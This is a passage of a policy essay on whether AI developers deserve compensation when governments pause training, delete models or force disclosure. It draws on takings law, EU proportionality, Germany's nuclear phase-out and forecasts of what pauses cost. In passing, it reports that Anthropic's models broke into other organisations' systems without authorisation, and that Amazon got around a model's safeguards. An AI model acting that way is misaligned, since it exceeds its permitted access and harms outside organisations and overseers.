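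Whether that law passes the test depends on how we count rights. If all 200 models belong to one company, it may be fair to apply K once. If they belong to 200 companies, each has its own right and could insist that K be applied separately. The law would then need a net benefit of more than $15 trillion. The additive rule doesn't specify how many times to apply K, which is another reason to prefer a multiplier for commercial losses.

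Tarsney's solution to the skier problem favours judging risks one at a time. He suggests that absolutists should evaluate each choice separately, so you may shoot both skiers if you may shoot each one individually. He applies this even if you hit both with one bullet, because you are still making two choices. But if you can only shoot both or neither, you are making a single choice, and shooting is forbidden. Tarsney admits that this is extremely counterintuitive.

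He also shows where judging risks separately can lead. Suppose you may run a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then it seems you may do so 1,000 times with different people, whether over your life, in one minute, or all at once with a single button. You will almost certainly kill someone, and on average you will kill ten people and save 10,000. It is hard to see why it should matter if you then learn that exactly ten will die, or learn their names. Permission to take a slight risk has become, by small steps, permission to kill ten people for certain. An absolutist has to reject one of the steps, while a threshold deontologist can accept the conclusion.

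One way to block the argument is to give each person a limited lifetime budget of risk. Tarsney finds it implausible that someone may be forbidden to take a risk that another person may take, merely because they have taken more risks before. A budget is much more natural for a regulator that limits the total risk from all developers. A developer whose model adds very little danger could then object to the size of its share, but not to having a limit, provided that the other developers have one too.

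Philosophers also disagree about whether small harms to many people can add up to outweigh a serious right. According to Cook, Samantha Brennan thinks that some harms are too trivial to count, so preventing any number of minor headaches could never justify a murder. She also thinks that infringing a right is justified only if at least one person who benefits has as much at stake as the person whose right is infringed. Cook objects that saving a million people's thumbs would then never justify removing one person's arm. He thinks even headaches count a little, though probably never enough to justify murder.

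Brennan's second condition would block a restriction that ruined a start-up founder in order to save each of 2 billion users $50, even though the savings total $100 billion. A safety pause with the same total benefit is harder to classify. If the pause averts the catastrophe, it saves 10 million people, each of whom had more at stake than the founder. But nobody knows beforehand who those people are, and the pause lowers the chance of dying by only about one in 800,000 for each of 8 billion people, which is worth $12.50 per person. If stakes are measured by those chances, nobody has as much at stake as the founder, and the pause fails the condition.

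It seems better to judge the harm by the lives that would be lost. A factory owner who poisons a river, knowing that somebody will die, can't defend himself by saying that each person downstream faced only a tiny risk. The case is less clear when nobody is likely to die, as in the pause example. But if the catastrophe happens, it will kill particular people, and each of them will lose far more than $12.50.

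## What do courts ask when a restriction is challenged?

Courts apply two kinds of rule to a challenged restriction. One allows a government to restrict an owner as long as it pays. The other forbids the restriction unless the government has a strong enough justification, no matter what it offers to pay. In the example of the cabin in the blizzard, the first kind would let in anyone who later covered the damage, while the second would let in only a hiker in real danger.

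The main American rule of the first kind is the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A taking is government action that counts as acquiring private property, and it is lawful if the government pays. A developer who wins a takings case therefore usually receives compensation, and the restriction stays in force.

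### When does a restriction count as a taking?

Seizure is the simplest case. *Per Se Non-Takings* (Davidson and Mulvaney) cites a 2015 decision in which the Supreme Court applied the Takings Clause automatically to physical seizures of personal property. In two cases from the Second World War, the Court treated taking over a business differently from ordering it to stop. The US government took over coal mines where strikes threatened production, and the Court made it pay. The government also ordered gold mines to close so that their resources could go to copper mining, and the Court held that it owed the owners nothing. An order to pause AI training is more like the gold mine closure.

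*AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) describes two stages of review for restrictions that leave the owner in possession. The court first asks whether the restriction removes all economically beneficial use of the property. David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina when the state banned building on them, and a trial court found that the ban had made them worthless. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that the state had to pay for such a total loss unless older principles of property law, such as nuisance, already prevented him from building. South Carolina eventually bought the lots and resold them for building. The state apparently valued the protection less once it had to pay for it, which is an argument for compensation that doesn't depend on the owner's rights.

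If some value remains, the court weighs three factors: how much value the owner lost, whether the restriction upset reasonable expectations behind the investment, and the character of the government's action. These factors come from a 1978 case in which New York City had refused to let Penn Central, the railway company that owned Grand Central Terminal, build an office tower on top of the station. The company lost, partly because it could still run the station at a reasonable profit. Musser says the third factor's meaning is often mysterious, but it counts against a government whose action resembles ordinary compulsory purchase.

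Courts can uphold a restriction even when it takes away nearly all of a property's value. In 1915 the Supreme Court let Los Angeles stop a brickyard from operating in a growing residential district, although the owner said this cut his land's value from $800,000 to $60,000.

Courts apply the same three factors to temporary bans. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), planners had halted construction around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while they worked out how to protect the water. The landowners argued that the total-loss rule applied because they had lost all use of their land for that time. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the land would recover its value when the ban ended. But it suggested that courts should be especially sceptical of a moratorium lasting more than a year.

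The clause also covers some intangible property. A pesticide law required the chemical company Monsanto to give the government secret research data, which officials could then use when approving competitors' products. In 1984, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property and that the government owed compensation for using data Monsanto had submitted while the law promised to keep it secret. Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of secrecy for data it submitted without such a promise.

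Some owners get no compensation even when the government destroys their property. Musser notes that governments need not always pay for what they take in an emergency, and that states have more freedom when they protect public health. When the US Army blew up oil depots in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese, the Supreme Court refused the oil companies compensation. It also let Virginia order people to cut down cedars that carried an apple tree disease, without paying for the cedars' lost value.

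Davidson and Mulvaney sort the cases in which courts refuse compensation under a fixed rule into two groups. In one group, courts treat the limit as part of ownership itself, as when an owner's use was a nuisance all along. In the other, courts accept that the government took or harmed property but refuse payment for an overriding reason, such as an emergency. This division closely matches the philosophers' dispute about the hiker. The nuisance cases fit the view that the owner's right never applied during the storm. The emergency cases fit the view that the storm overrides the right. However, philosophers who hold that second view expect a debt afterwards, while these courts recognise none.

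### A one-year pause and a deleted model

Suppose Congress pauses the training of all large models for a year and separately orders one company to permanently delete a finished model.

| Question | One-year pause in training | Permanent deletion of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Does the government acquire anything? | No | No, unless officials keep a copy |
| Does the owner lose all value? | No, because the chips can still run existing models | Yes for the weights, but not for the company's data, code and know-how |
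| Does it upset reasonable expectations? | Probably not, after years of public debate about pauses | Perhaps, if no law provided for deletion when training began |
| What is the character of the action? | A general rule to prevent harm | An order against one company |
| Is compensation likely? | Very unlikely | Unlikely if the model is dangerous, but possible if it is harmless |

The loss from the pause would be small by the standards of these cases. If a company's chips stay useful for five years and it normally uses a quarter of their capacity for training, leaving that quarter idle for a year wastes about 5 per cent of the total capacity it bought. The brickyard's owner lost more than 90 per cent and still received no compensation. A start-up founder might lose her whole business, but most of that loss would be profits from a model that doesn't exist yet, and courts are reluctant to treat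 hoped-for profits as property.

*Tahoe-Sierra* is less helpful to the government here than it first appears. A lakeside plot is as good for building after a 32-month moratorium as it was before, but a developer's chips go out of date during a pause. A court could fairly treat their lost value as a permanent loss, though it would still fall far short of a total one.

Deletion makes the weights worthless, but that may help a developer less than it would help a landowner. In *Lucas*, the Supreme Court said that owners of personal property, unlike landowners, should expect that new rules might destroy its value, at least if they can profit from it only by selling it or making it for sale. Judges have disagreed about how far this goes. When Massachusetts tried to make tobacco companies reveal their ingredients, a federal appeals court struck the law down 2-1. One judge in the majority thought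 that disclosure would be a total loss of the secret. The other thought that the total-loss rule covered only land, but that the law failed the three-factor test.

If a model endangers lives, the emergency and public health exceptions probably defeat the developer's takings claim. The claim is strongest if officials delete a harmless model when they had time to check it, or if they keep a working copy, which would be close to a physical seizure. In 2021 American regulators got the photo app company Everalbum to agree to destroy facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. That was a settlement over alleged deception, so no court had to decide whether deletion is a taking.

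### xAI and the secrecy of training data

A law that makes a company publish its secrets threatens its property more directly than a pause does, because a trade secret ceases to exist once everybody knows it. Musser explains that AI companies depend on trade secrecy. Model weights come from a mathematical process with no human author, so copyright probably doesn't cover them, and patents cover only some AI inventions.

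California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law lists twelve topics, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and applies to models released since 2022. Its main aim is to inform consumers, but it also bears on safety. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a guide from an advocacy group that supports the law, argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Without disclosure, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has removed it.

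Elon Musk's company xAI sued over California's AI training data law on 29 December 2025, claiming among other things that the law took its trade secrets without payment. The next day, it published a short summary that it said revealed no secrets. On 4 March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law during the case. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but xAI had described the industry in general terms and never alleged that its own datasets or cleaning methods were distinctive.

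xAI has an awkward problem here, since it has to prove that it owns a valuable secret without revealing the secret. But the law doesn't demand much detail. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, gives the example of a company that has invented a better way to filter data. It could disclose that it filters its data without explaining how. California can argue that disclosure is only a condition of doing business in the state, and that a company which dislikes the condition can stay away. Hattingh considers this argument much weaker for the older models, because nobody can now decide not to have released a model in 2023.

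xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. That court had recently rejected a similar claim in the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), about an Oregon law under which officials may publish drug companies' secrets if the public interest requires it. The court held that none of the three factors favoured the companies. A summary of the ruling, which the drug makers' association PhRMA (2026) attached to its petition to the Supreme Court, shows that a judge who dissented on other points agreed about this one. Oregon's trade secret law had long contained a public-interest exception, so no company could reasonably expect complete secrecy.

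The petition described in SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026) raises the question of whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever have reasonable expectations about their trade secrets. If they can't, a government could weaken companies' rights simply by regulating their industry heavily. As with investors who saw regulation coming, a company's expectation of regulation should count against it only if the regulation is legitimate.

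*9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case at its appeal hearing on 18 November and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws. Much of the argument on appeal concerns free speech. In a supporting brief, for instance, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) compares the summary to a list of ingredients and defends it entirely on free-speech grounds.

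### The $100 million suit against Hill County

On 12 May 2026, the commissioners of Hill County in Texas voted 3-2 to stop new data centres, power generation and large batteries in unincorporated areas for a year. They wanted time to study the effects on water, electricity, emergency services and local infrastructure. Most local moratoria on data centres have similar aims. Such a ban works like a limit on computing power, but a ruling on it would give little guidance on whether a government may impose such a limit because the resulting models are dangerous.

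RCM Hill, a company planning a 1,235-megawatt data centre near Hillsboro, sued for $100 million. According to KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026), the company said it had spent more than 16 months and nearly $1 million on the project, and had contracts to buy over 800 acres for more than $80 million. Most of the $100 million must therefore have been for what it expected to gain or might owe, rather than what it had already spent.

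According to National Law Review's *Machines Fight Back* (2026), the company claimed compensation under the total-loss rule and, failing that, under the three factors. It also argued that the moratorium was void because Texas counties have only the powers that the state gives them. If that argument succeeded, the county couldn't keep the moratorium by paying compensation. It was probably the stronger argument. The county's own attorney had warned the commissioners that they might lack the authority, and according to the complaint, the county judge, who presides over the commissioners, called the proposal "illegal" before the vote.

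The commissioners repealed the moratorium on 4 June, after 23 days, and replaced it with a review process that requires developers to give more information about water, traffic, noise and the local economy. RCM Hill kept the suit going at first, arguing that it had suffered damage the moment the moratorium passed. Even a short ban can cause a large loss. The company said this one might keep it out of the Texas grid operator's planning round, which could delay the project by a year or more.

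By mid-July the company had withdrawn the suit, and the county had agreed to pay $100,000 towards the company's legal fees, according to KXXV's *Data center developer drops lawsuit after U-turn by Hill County*. No court ruled on the takings claim. It would probably have failed under *Tahoe-Sierra*, but the commissioners had repealed the ban to protect taxpayers from the possible cost of losing. For a small government, a rule that only requires compensation can deter almost as much as a prohibition. The federal government could afford the same risk, so takings law may restrain a county worried about its water supply more than it restrains the officials who can shut down a frontier model.

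### Rights to compute and rights to speak

Montana adopted a rule of the second kind in April 2025. Under its Right to Compute law, new restrictions on AI must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to fulfil a compelling government interest in public health or safety. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank that supports such laws, reports that Montana also requires companies to have a shutdown mechanism that returns control to humans within a reasonable time, and to review their risks every year. However, the law's limits on restrictions make it harder for officials to order a shutdown.

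In early 2026, legislators in Ohio, New Hampshire and South Carolina were considering similar bills, and some in New Hampshire wanted to put the right into the state constitution. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for state legislators, has published one called the *Right to Compute Act*. It defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order" that the government can't achieve by less restrictive means. Its examples include preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and stopping nuisances from data centre buildings. A county could therefore act against a noisy data centre. A ban on all new data centres while officials study the water supply would be much harder to defend, because the county could instead examine each project separately, as Hill County now does.

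The narrow tailoring requirement would rule out many compute limits. A cap on all large data centres would also stop hospitals and weather forecasters from using them, so a court would ask why the state had not limited only the dangerous use. A measure aimed at training, like the proposal for chips that can run models but can't train them, would have a better chance. Preventing mass deaths is surely an interest of the highest order, so the dispute would be over whether the state could show, before anything had gone wrong, that the restriction was needed. Häggström wants developers to have to show that their models are safe, but these laws put the burden of proof on the government.

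The protection is weaker than its wording suggests. ALEC's version covers only the use of computers "for lawful purposes", so a state might try to avoid it by first outlawing a particular kind of training. A legislature can also repeal or override its own earlier statute. Such laws therefore mainly restrain counties, cities and state agencies, unless they become part of a constitution. They can't restrain the federal government, so the Commerce Department could have issued its order against Fable 5 regardless of Montana's law.

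American courts apply a demanding test to restrictions on speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine a licensing system for releasing AI models and a law that would let the government classify AI research as secret. They think courts would presume the secrecy law unconstitutional unless the government showed that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Licensing would be much easier to defend, because the US Constitution probably doesn't treat model weights as speech, and courts accept licensing even for some kinds of speech if it has proper procedural safeguards. They expect the constitutional guarantee of due process to cause few problems.

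A developer in the United States would thus have stronger protection for publishing a paper about a dangerous model than for selling the model. This fits Rawls's list of basic liberties, but it is troubling for safety if anyone could use the paper to build the model.

### Proportionality in Europe

European courts use a test called proportionality. They ask whether a restriction has a legitimate aim, whether it helps achieve that aim, whether a milder measure would work equally well, and whether the benefit is worth the burden on the right it restricts. A restriction has to pass every step.

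Commercial interests count as rights under this test. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business and the right to property. The European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty, protects the peaceful enjoyment of possessions by "every natural or legal person", which includes companies. But European judges let governments limit the freedom to conduct a business for many public purposes. The broadcaster Sky, for example, had bought exclusive Austrian rights to Europa League football matches but had to let a rival show short extracts in its news. Sky could charge the rival only for the extra cost of access to the signal, which was zero. In 2013 the EU's highest court ruled against Sky.

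Courts have also accepted precautions against uncertain dangers. The EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic in animal feed, because its use might make human infections harder to treat. Pfizer, the only company in the world that made it, argued that nobody had proved the danger. An EU court upheld the ban in 2002, holding that officials may act before the science is certain, but only after a proper scientific assessment and not on conjecture alone. Under that standard, officials could withdraw an AI model without proof that it would cause a disaster, but they would need some scientific evidence of the danger.

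### How Germany closed its nuclear plants

Germany's nuclear phase-out is the best-known European case of a government closing a lawful industry for safety reasons. In 2002, the country limited how much more electricity each reactor could produce. In late 2010, parliament raised the limits, extending the reactors' lives by an average of twelve years. A few months later, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, parliament reversed the extension and set fixed closing dates, the last at the end of 2022. The energy companies E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall challenged the 2011 changes in the Federal Constitutional Court.

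The court ruled in December 2016 that parliament had been entitled to close the reactors. It held that the closures weren't expropriation because the state had acquired nothing, an argument that resembles the American reasoning about the gold mines. The judges also accepted Fukushima as a reason for parliament to move faster, even without new findings about the dangers of German reactors. The court therefore found most of the law proportionate, but it also found that the law burdened the companies unfairly in two respects.

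Because of the fixed dates, RWE and Vattenfall could not use all their 2002 electricity allowances in their own plants. Companies had also invested in their reactors in the months after parliament promised to let the reactors run longer, and the reversal made that spending useless. The state had to compensate for both losses, with money or in some other way. It owed nothing for the extra years of operation, because parliament had granted them for political reasons and the companies had done nothing to earn them.

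Parliament's first attempt at a compensation law, in 2018, didn't satisfy the court. In 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.4 billion, including roughly €1.4 billion to Vattenfall and €880 million to RWE. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because of an energy crisis.

The ruling doesn't fit either kind of rule exactly, because the state needed a good reason to close the reactors and had one, but part of the burden became acceptable only with compensation. The ruling also treats money a company has spent differently from profits it hoped to make. Suppose a government licenses a model, the developer spends $200 million preparing to sell it, and parliament then cancels the licence without learning anything new about the model. On the German reasoning, the developer has a good claim to the $200 million but a poor one to the billions it hoped to earn. Anthropic,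 which says it told officials about Fable 5 beforehand and heard no objection, would have a weaker claim, because officials who don't object haven't promised anything.

### An EU order to withdraw a model

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to make the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. Suppose the Commission's experts find that a new model gives useful help with making a dangerous virus, and the Commission orders the provider to withdraw it throughout the EU.

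Protecting lives is a legitimate aim. If emails showed that officials really wanted to help a European competitor, the order would fail at once. A judge who suspected a hidden motive, as in the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, would look at how officials had treated similar companies.

The Commission then has to show that withdrawing the model would reduce the danger. If rival models give the same help, or people have already downloaded the weights, an order against one provider may protect hardly anyone. But the withdrawal doesn't have to remove the whole danger, and a court would probably be satisfied if withdrawal made the virus noticeably harder to build.

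The provider's best chance is usually the third step, where it can propose a milder measure. It could offer to block questions about viruses, or to limit the model to customers whose identity it has checked. The AI Act allows for such offers, because the Commission may ask for safeguards instead of withdrawal, talk to the provider before acting, and make the provider's promises binding. But a milder measure defeats the order only if it would protect people equally well. When Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic needed more than two weeks to train a classifier, test it and return the model to sale. A promise to fix the fault later gives no protection in the meantime, so a court could uphold a suspension until the fix was ready and still reject a permanent recall.

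Last, the court compares the restriction's benefit with its burden. If withdrawal would cost the provider €2 billion but remove a small but real chance of an epidemic, the Commission would almost certainly win. It might lose if withdrawal would only prevent a slight increase in spam. Between these extremes, European judges generally leave technical and political choices to the officials who made them, and overturn only clear mistakes. A provider that loses on the substance might still win on procedure if the Commission gave no reasons or refused to hear the provider's side.

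### Is proportionality a kind of threshold deontology?

In *Constitutional Proportionality and Moral Deontology*, Spector argues that proportionality gives rights real importance. Critics say it ignores rights, because a judge who compares benefits and burdens is simply trying to produce the best overall result. Spector distinguishes four ways in which a theory that takes rights seriously can settle conflicts between them. Two of these, which he calls balance deontology and threshold deontology, are matters of degree, unlike derogation and hierarchy. He thinks proportionality relies on the first two, so it resembles threshold deontology without being identical to it.

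The resemblance depends almost entirely on the last step. A utilitarian would also accept the first three steps, which require a measure to have a good aim, work and do no needless damage, so only the last can distinguish rights from welfare. Under the multiplicative rule, a judge who upholds any restriction whose benefit exceeds its burden is using a multiplier of 1, which is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A judge who demands a benefit clearly greater than the burden is using a higher multiplier and applying a threshold. European courts rarely make clear which they are doing. The Charter also contains a rule closer to absolutism, that no restriction may destroy the "essence" of a right, however great the benefit.

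Montana's standard looks more like threshold deontology. The state's interest must be compelling before a court considers how carefully officials drafted the restriction, so even a large number of small public benefits would presumably not be enough.

Spector objects that proportionality works in practice much like utilitarian balancing, because it requires judges to rely on intuition and so lets them decide arbitrarily. He prefers rules of priority that people adopt after moral deliberation and then commit themselves to, which he thinks suit the rule of law better. For AI, under such rules, preventing mass deaths might come before any commercial interest, and a company's right to a hearing before administrative convenience. Developers would then know in advance which interests take priority. But a simple ranking handles probability badly. If preventing mass deaths always came first, a one-in-a-billion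 chance of a catastrophe would justify any shutdown, so the rule would need a minimum level of risk, and choosing that level would reopen the argument about thresholds.

### From legal tests to moral ones

A court can have good reasons to reject a morally sound claim. Judges know less about technology than regulators do, and a city that had to pay for every fall in property values could hardly govern. These are reasons for judicial caution, but they don't show that the owner of a closed business has no moral claim. Michelman's test can also reject a morally sound claim, since it can recommend against payment merely because payment is hard to arrange.

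Compensation doesn't show that the recipient deserved it. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, Parliament set aside £20 million for the slave owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved. Davidson and Mulvaney cite abolition in the United States as an example of a change that declared an interest not to be legitimate property. The owners lost something valuable that the law had protected, but they never had a moral right to it.

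Davidson and Mulvaney find that no single justification explains all the cases in which American courts refuse compensation, and that some justifications are much more attractive than others. This matters for anyone who cites those cases to show that the government owes nothing after a justified shutdown. The cedar trees in Virginia were themselves spreading a disease, whereas the army destroyed harmless oil depots in Manila only because an enemy might have used them. Neither group of owners received the value of what the government destroyed, yet the oil companies seem to have had a better moral claim, for the same reason that the dock's owners had a better claim than the owner of a mad dog. A carefully protected model that the government shuts down because foreign spies might steal it is more like the depots than the trees.

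Agreement among courts is better evidence. American and German judges both care whether the government acquired the property or only stopped its use, and whether it broke a promise the owner had relied on. They reached these views after hearing both sides of real disputes, so the views resemble the considered judgements that Cook wants to collect. But courts in different countries copy one another, and proportionality spread largely from German law, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently. Courts also provide almost no numbers. A judge who finds a shutdown proportionate decides that the danger was great enough in that case, and usually doesn't have to say how small a danger would still have justified it.

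## What do pauses, shutdowns and compute limits cost in practice?

A judge can often decide a case without calculating exactly what a restriction costs, but applying the moral theories requires figures, and the right figure depends on the theory.

On a welfare-based account, the relevant cost is the total loss to society, after subtracting whatever rivals gain. On a rights-based account, the rivals' gain doesn't weaken the developer's complaint, since the money went to somebody else. The strength of that complaint depends on what share of its value the developer loses, whether it can recover the loss, and whether the loss falls on thousands of shareholders or on one founder.

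Company accounts show revenue, which answers neither question, so researchers have to estimate the cost of a restriction indirectly.

### Forecasts from before and after the June order

In *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), FutureSearch tried to estimate the financial effect of suspending Fable 5. On 18 June, while Fable was still off the market, it updated the entire financial forecast for Anthropic that it had made before the order and compared the two versions. After the order ended, it re-ran the two parts it thought the order had changed: Anthropic's value and the date of its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public.

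| Forecast for Anthropic | Before the order | During the suspension | After the order ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue rate in May 2027, median | $93 billion | $93 billion | Not re-run |
| Value 90 days after the IPO, median | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion | About $1.1 trillion |
| Value 90 days after the IPO, low end | $750 billion | $627 billion | About $720 billion |
| IPO date, median | 20 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | November 2026 |
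| IPO date, late end | May 2027 | April 2028 | Some time in 2027 |

The low end is the value that FutureSearch thought Anthropic had a nine-in-ten chance of beating.

The order hardly changed the outcome FutureSearch thought most likely, because Claude Code, Anthropic's fastest-growing product, ran on older models that the order didn't cover. But the bad outcomes became worse. Anthropic would have had to warn investors that the government could switch off its best product at short notice, and a long standoff might have delayed the IPO by more than a year. The low-end valuation fell by $123 billion, or 16 per cent, and regained $93 billion once the order ended. FutureSearch didn't expect a full recovery, because investors now knew that such an order was possible.

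For about two weeks, Anthropic's owners faced a worse version of an already unlikely outcome, but the company did not lose $123 billion. Investors who kept their shares recovered most of the value, while an employee who had to sell some in late June, to a buyer worried about the order, would have taken a permanent loss. That difference matters on a rights-based account because each owner has a separate complaint.

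The method's main weakness is that other events also affected the forecast between the two versions. SpaceX went public at a high price in the same period, which led FutureSearch to raise its estimates for large AI companies in general, so the median valuation rose during the suspension. If the SpaceX news also raised the low end, the $123 billion figure understates the damage from the order. FutureSearch had to judge which changes the order caused, and another forecaster might have judged differently.

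Anthropic priced its IPO on 18 November, four weeks before the median date in the June forecast. This fits the view that the order did little lasting damage, though nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The forecast covers only Anthropic, so it leaves out customers' losses and rivals' gains.

### Why Anthropic's revenue can't settle the question

Anthropic's later filings make the suspension look harmless, or even helpful. The company's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on the German site Aktiencheck. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, which included the whole suspension, and growth slowed to 47 per cent in the third, after Fable had come back.

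Anthropic's revenue growth in the second quarter does not show that the suspension raised sales. Revenue averaged about $127 million a day that quarter, or roughly $2.3 billion over eighteen days. If the loss of Fable cut that by 5 per cent, it cost the company about $115 million. That is 1 per cent of the quarter's revenue, too little to detect when revenue grew by almost $7 billion.

Even a larger effect would be hard to detect. Fable had almost no sales history to compare with. Some customers probably used Anthropic's older models while Fable was off, and others may have put off buying until July, which would move revenue from the second quarter to the third. Anthropic also switched Fable off for everyone, so there was no unaffected group of customers for comparison.

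### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

When Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, people in neighbouring countries kept their access, so they can serve as a comparison group for measuring the ban's effects. At the end of March, the Italian data protection authority found that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a mass scale to train its models. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later.

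Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, measured how the ban affected programmers' output. They used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and publish code, and a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in Italian users' output with the change among users in other European countries. If both groups' output would otherwise have changed in the same way, the difference between the two changes is the effect of the ban.

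Among users who belonged to an organisation, the chance of publishing a software release fell by about 50 per cent in the first two business days, but output soon recovered. Users without an organisation showed no clear effect. Many of the missing releases probably came out a few days late, since the affected users' total activity on GitHub didn't change noticeably.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that Italians increased their use of tools for bypassing internet blocks. Some of them had probably got around the ban, so the recovery doesn't show that programmers could easily do without ChatGPT. Users couldn't bypass the June 2026 shutdown this way, because Anthropic had switched Fable off everywhere.

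The follow-up paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found that during Italy's ChatGPT ban, experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly wrote more and better code. It also notes that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, stayed available in Italy throughout. The ban therefore shows what users lose when one product disappears but a close substitute remains. It is a reasonable guide to the effects of an order against a single company's model, but it would understate the losses from a shutdown that covered every model.

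Bertomeu and co-authors found that, during the same ban, Italian companies whose business was more exposed to generative AI had lower stock returns than less exposed companies. The lower returns may partly reflect fear of a longer ban, since investors in April 2023 didn't know it would last only a month.

All three studies measure losses to users and other businesses, not to OpenAI. Their evidence is also from 2023, when companies relied on AI far less, so a month without it would probably cost them more today.

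### Pauses that companies chose

For two weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, on the models it was preparing to release. Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems. The company stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), and suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*.

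On 30 November Amodei announced Anthropic's next pause, which didn't follow an incident. The company would delay pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Amodei isn't satisfied with progress on safety by then.

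These pauses probably cost less than compulsory ones of the same length would, because a company that chooses when to pause and what to stop will tend to stop the work it can most easily spare. Anthropic continued smaller research projects, which Amodei expects to make up for part of the delay. It also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A pause required by law might stop the smaller projects too, and might begin at the worst time for the company.

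Companies also have a reason to make their sacrifices sound large. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but writes that at other times it doesn't, or circumstances force its decision.

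Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the six-week delay, adding about $190 billion to its value. The rise suggests that investors didn't regard the delay as a disaster, but it doesn't show that they expected it to cost nothing. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* lists other reasons for the rise. Reports said the company was about to publish research on encryption security, traders guessed that November revenue had beaten expectations, and the shares were joining stock indices that many funds track. The delay could have lowered the share price by 3 per cent while other news raised it by 19 per cent.

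### Pausing alone and pausing together

Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Suppose companies A and B each release a new model every six months, A in January and July, and B in April and October. The company with the newer model earns $3 billion a month and the other earns $2 billion, so each is ahead half the time. If A alone falls six weeks behind schedule and never catches up, it is ahead for only a month and a half in every six months and loses $1.5 billion every half-year. If both companies slip by six weeks, A loses $1.5 billion only once, while it waits to overtake B, and after that each is ahead half the time again.

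In both cases B gains what A loses, so these amounts cancel out in a welfare-based account. The account still has to include the loss to customers, who wait longer for better models. If A pauses alone, customers can still buy B's new model on time, but if both pause, they can't buy a new model from either company. A shared pause can therefore cost the company that wants to be careful less than pausing alone, while leaving everyone else worse off.

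A shared pause also favors whichever company is ahead when it starts, because it extends that company's lead. A company that proposes such a pause just after releasing the best model on the market may be sincere, but its rivals have reason to be suspicious.

Companies' fear of pausing while competitors continue has already changed what they promise. When Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to stop training under certain conditions, Firstpost reports, its co-founder Jared Kaplan said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI's leaders wrote in November that without common safety rules, a cautious company will lose out to reckless ones. Yet both companies paused unilaterally in 2026. Each pause lasted only weeks, and each company decided when to resume, which is much less risky for a company than a promise that could keep it from competing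 for years.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune (2026) that these pauses were a good first step. He wants the leading companies to slow down in predictable ways that outsiders can check. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes one way to do this. If a company's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, the company pauses the related work, and other developers do the same once notified. They resume only after the danger has been analysed and adequate precautions are in place. Because the others pause too, the company that found the problem doesn't fall behind for testing its model.

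Such an agreement might break competition law, however, which is why Amodei has asked for antitrust waivers.

This gives governments a reason to prefer general rules. A company ordered to pause bears the full cost of stopping while its competitors continue, and singling it out may also be unfair. If several companies' models are equally dangerous, a rule covering all of them prevents more harm and costs each company less. But the government must then justify restricting each company, and it cannot do so for one whose model is safe.

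### Building the pause into the chips

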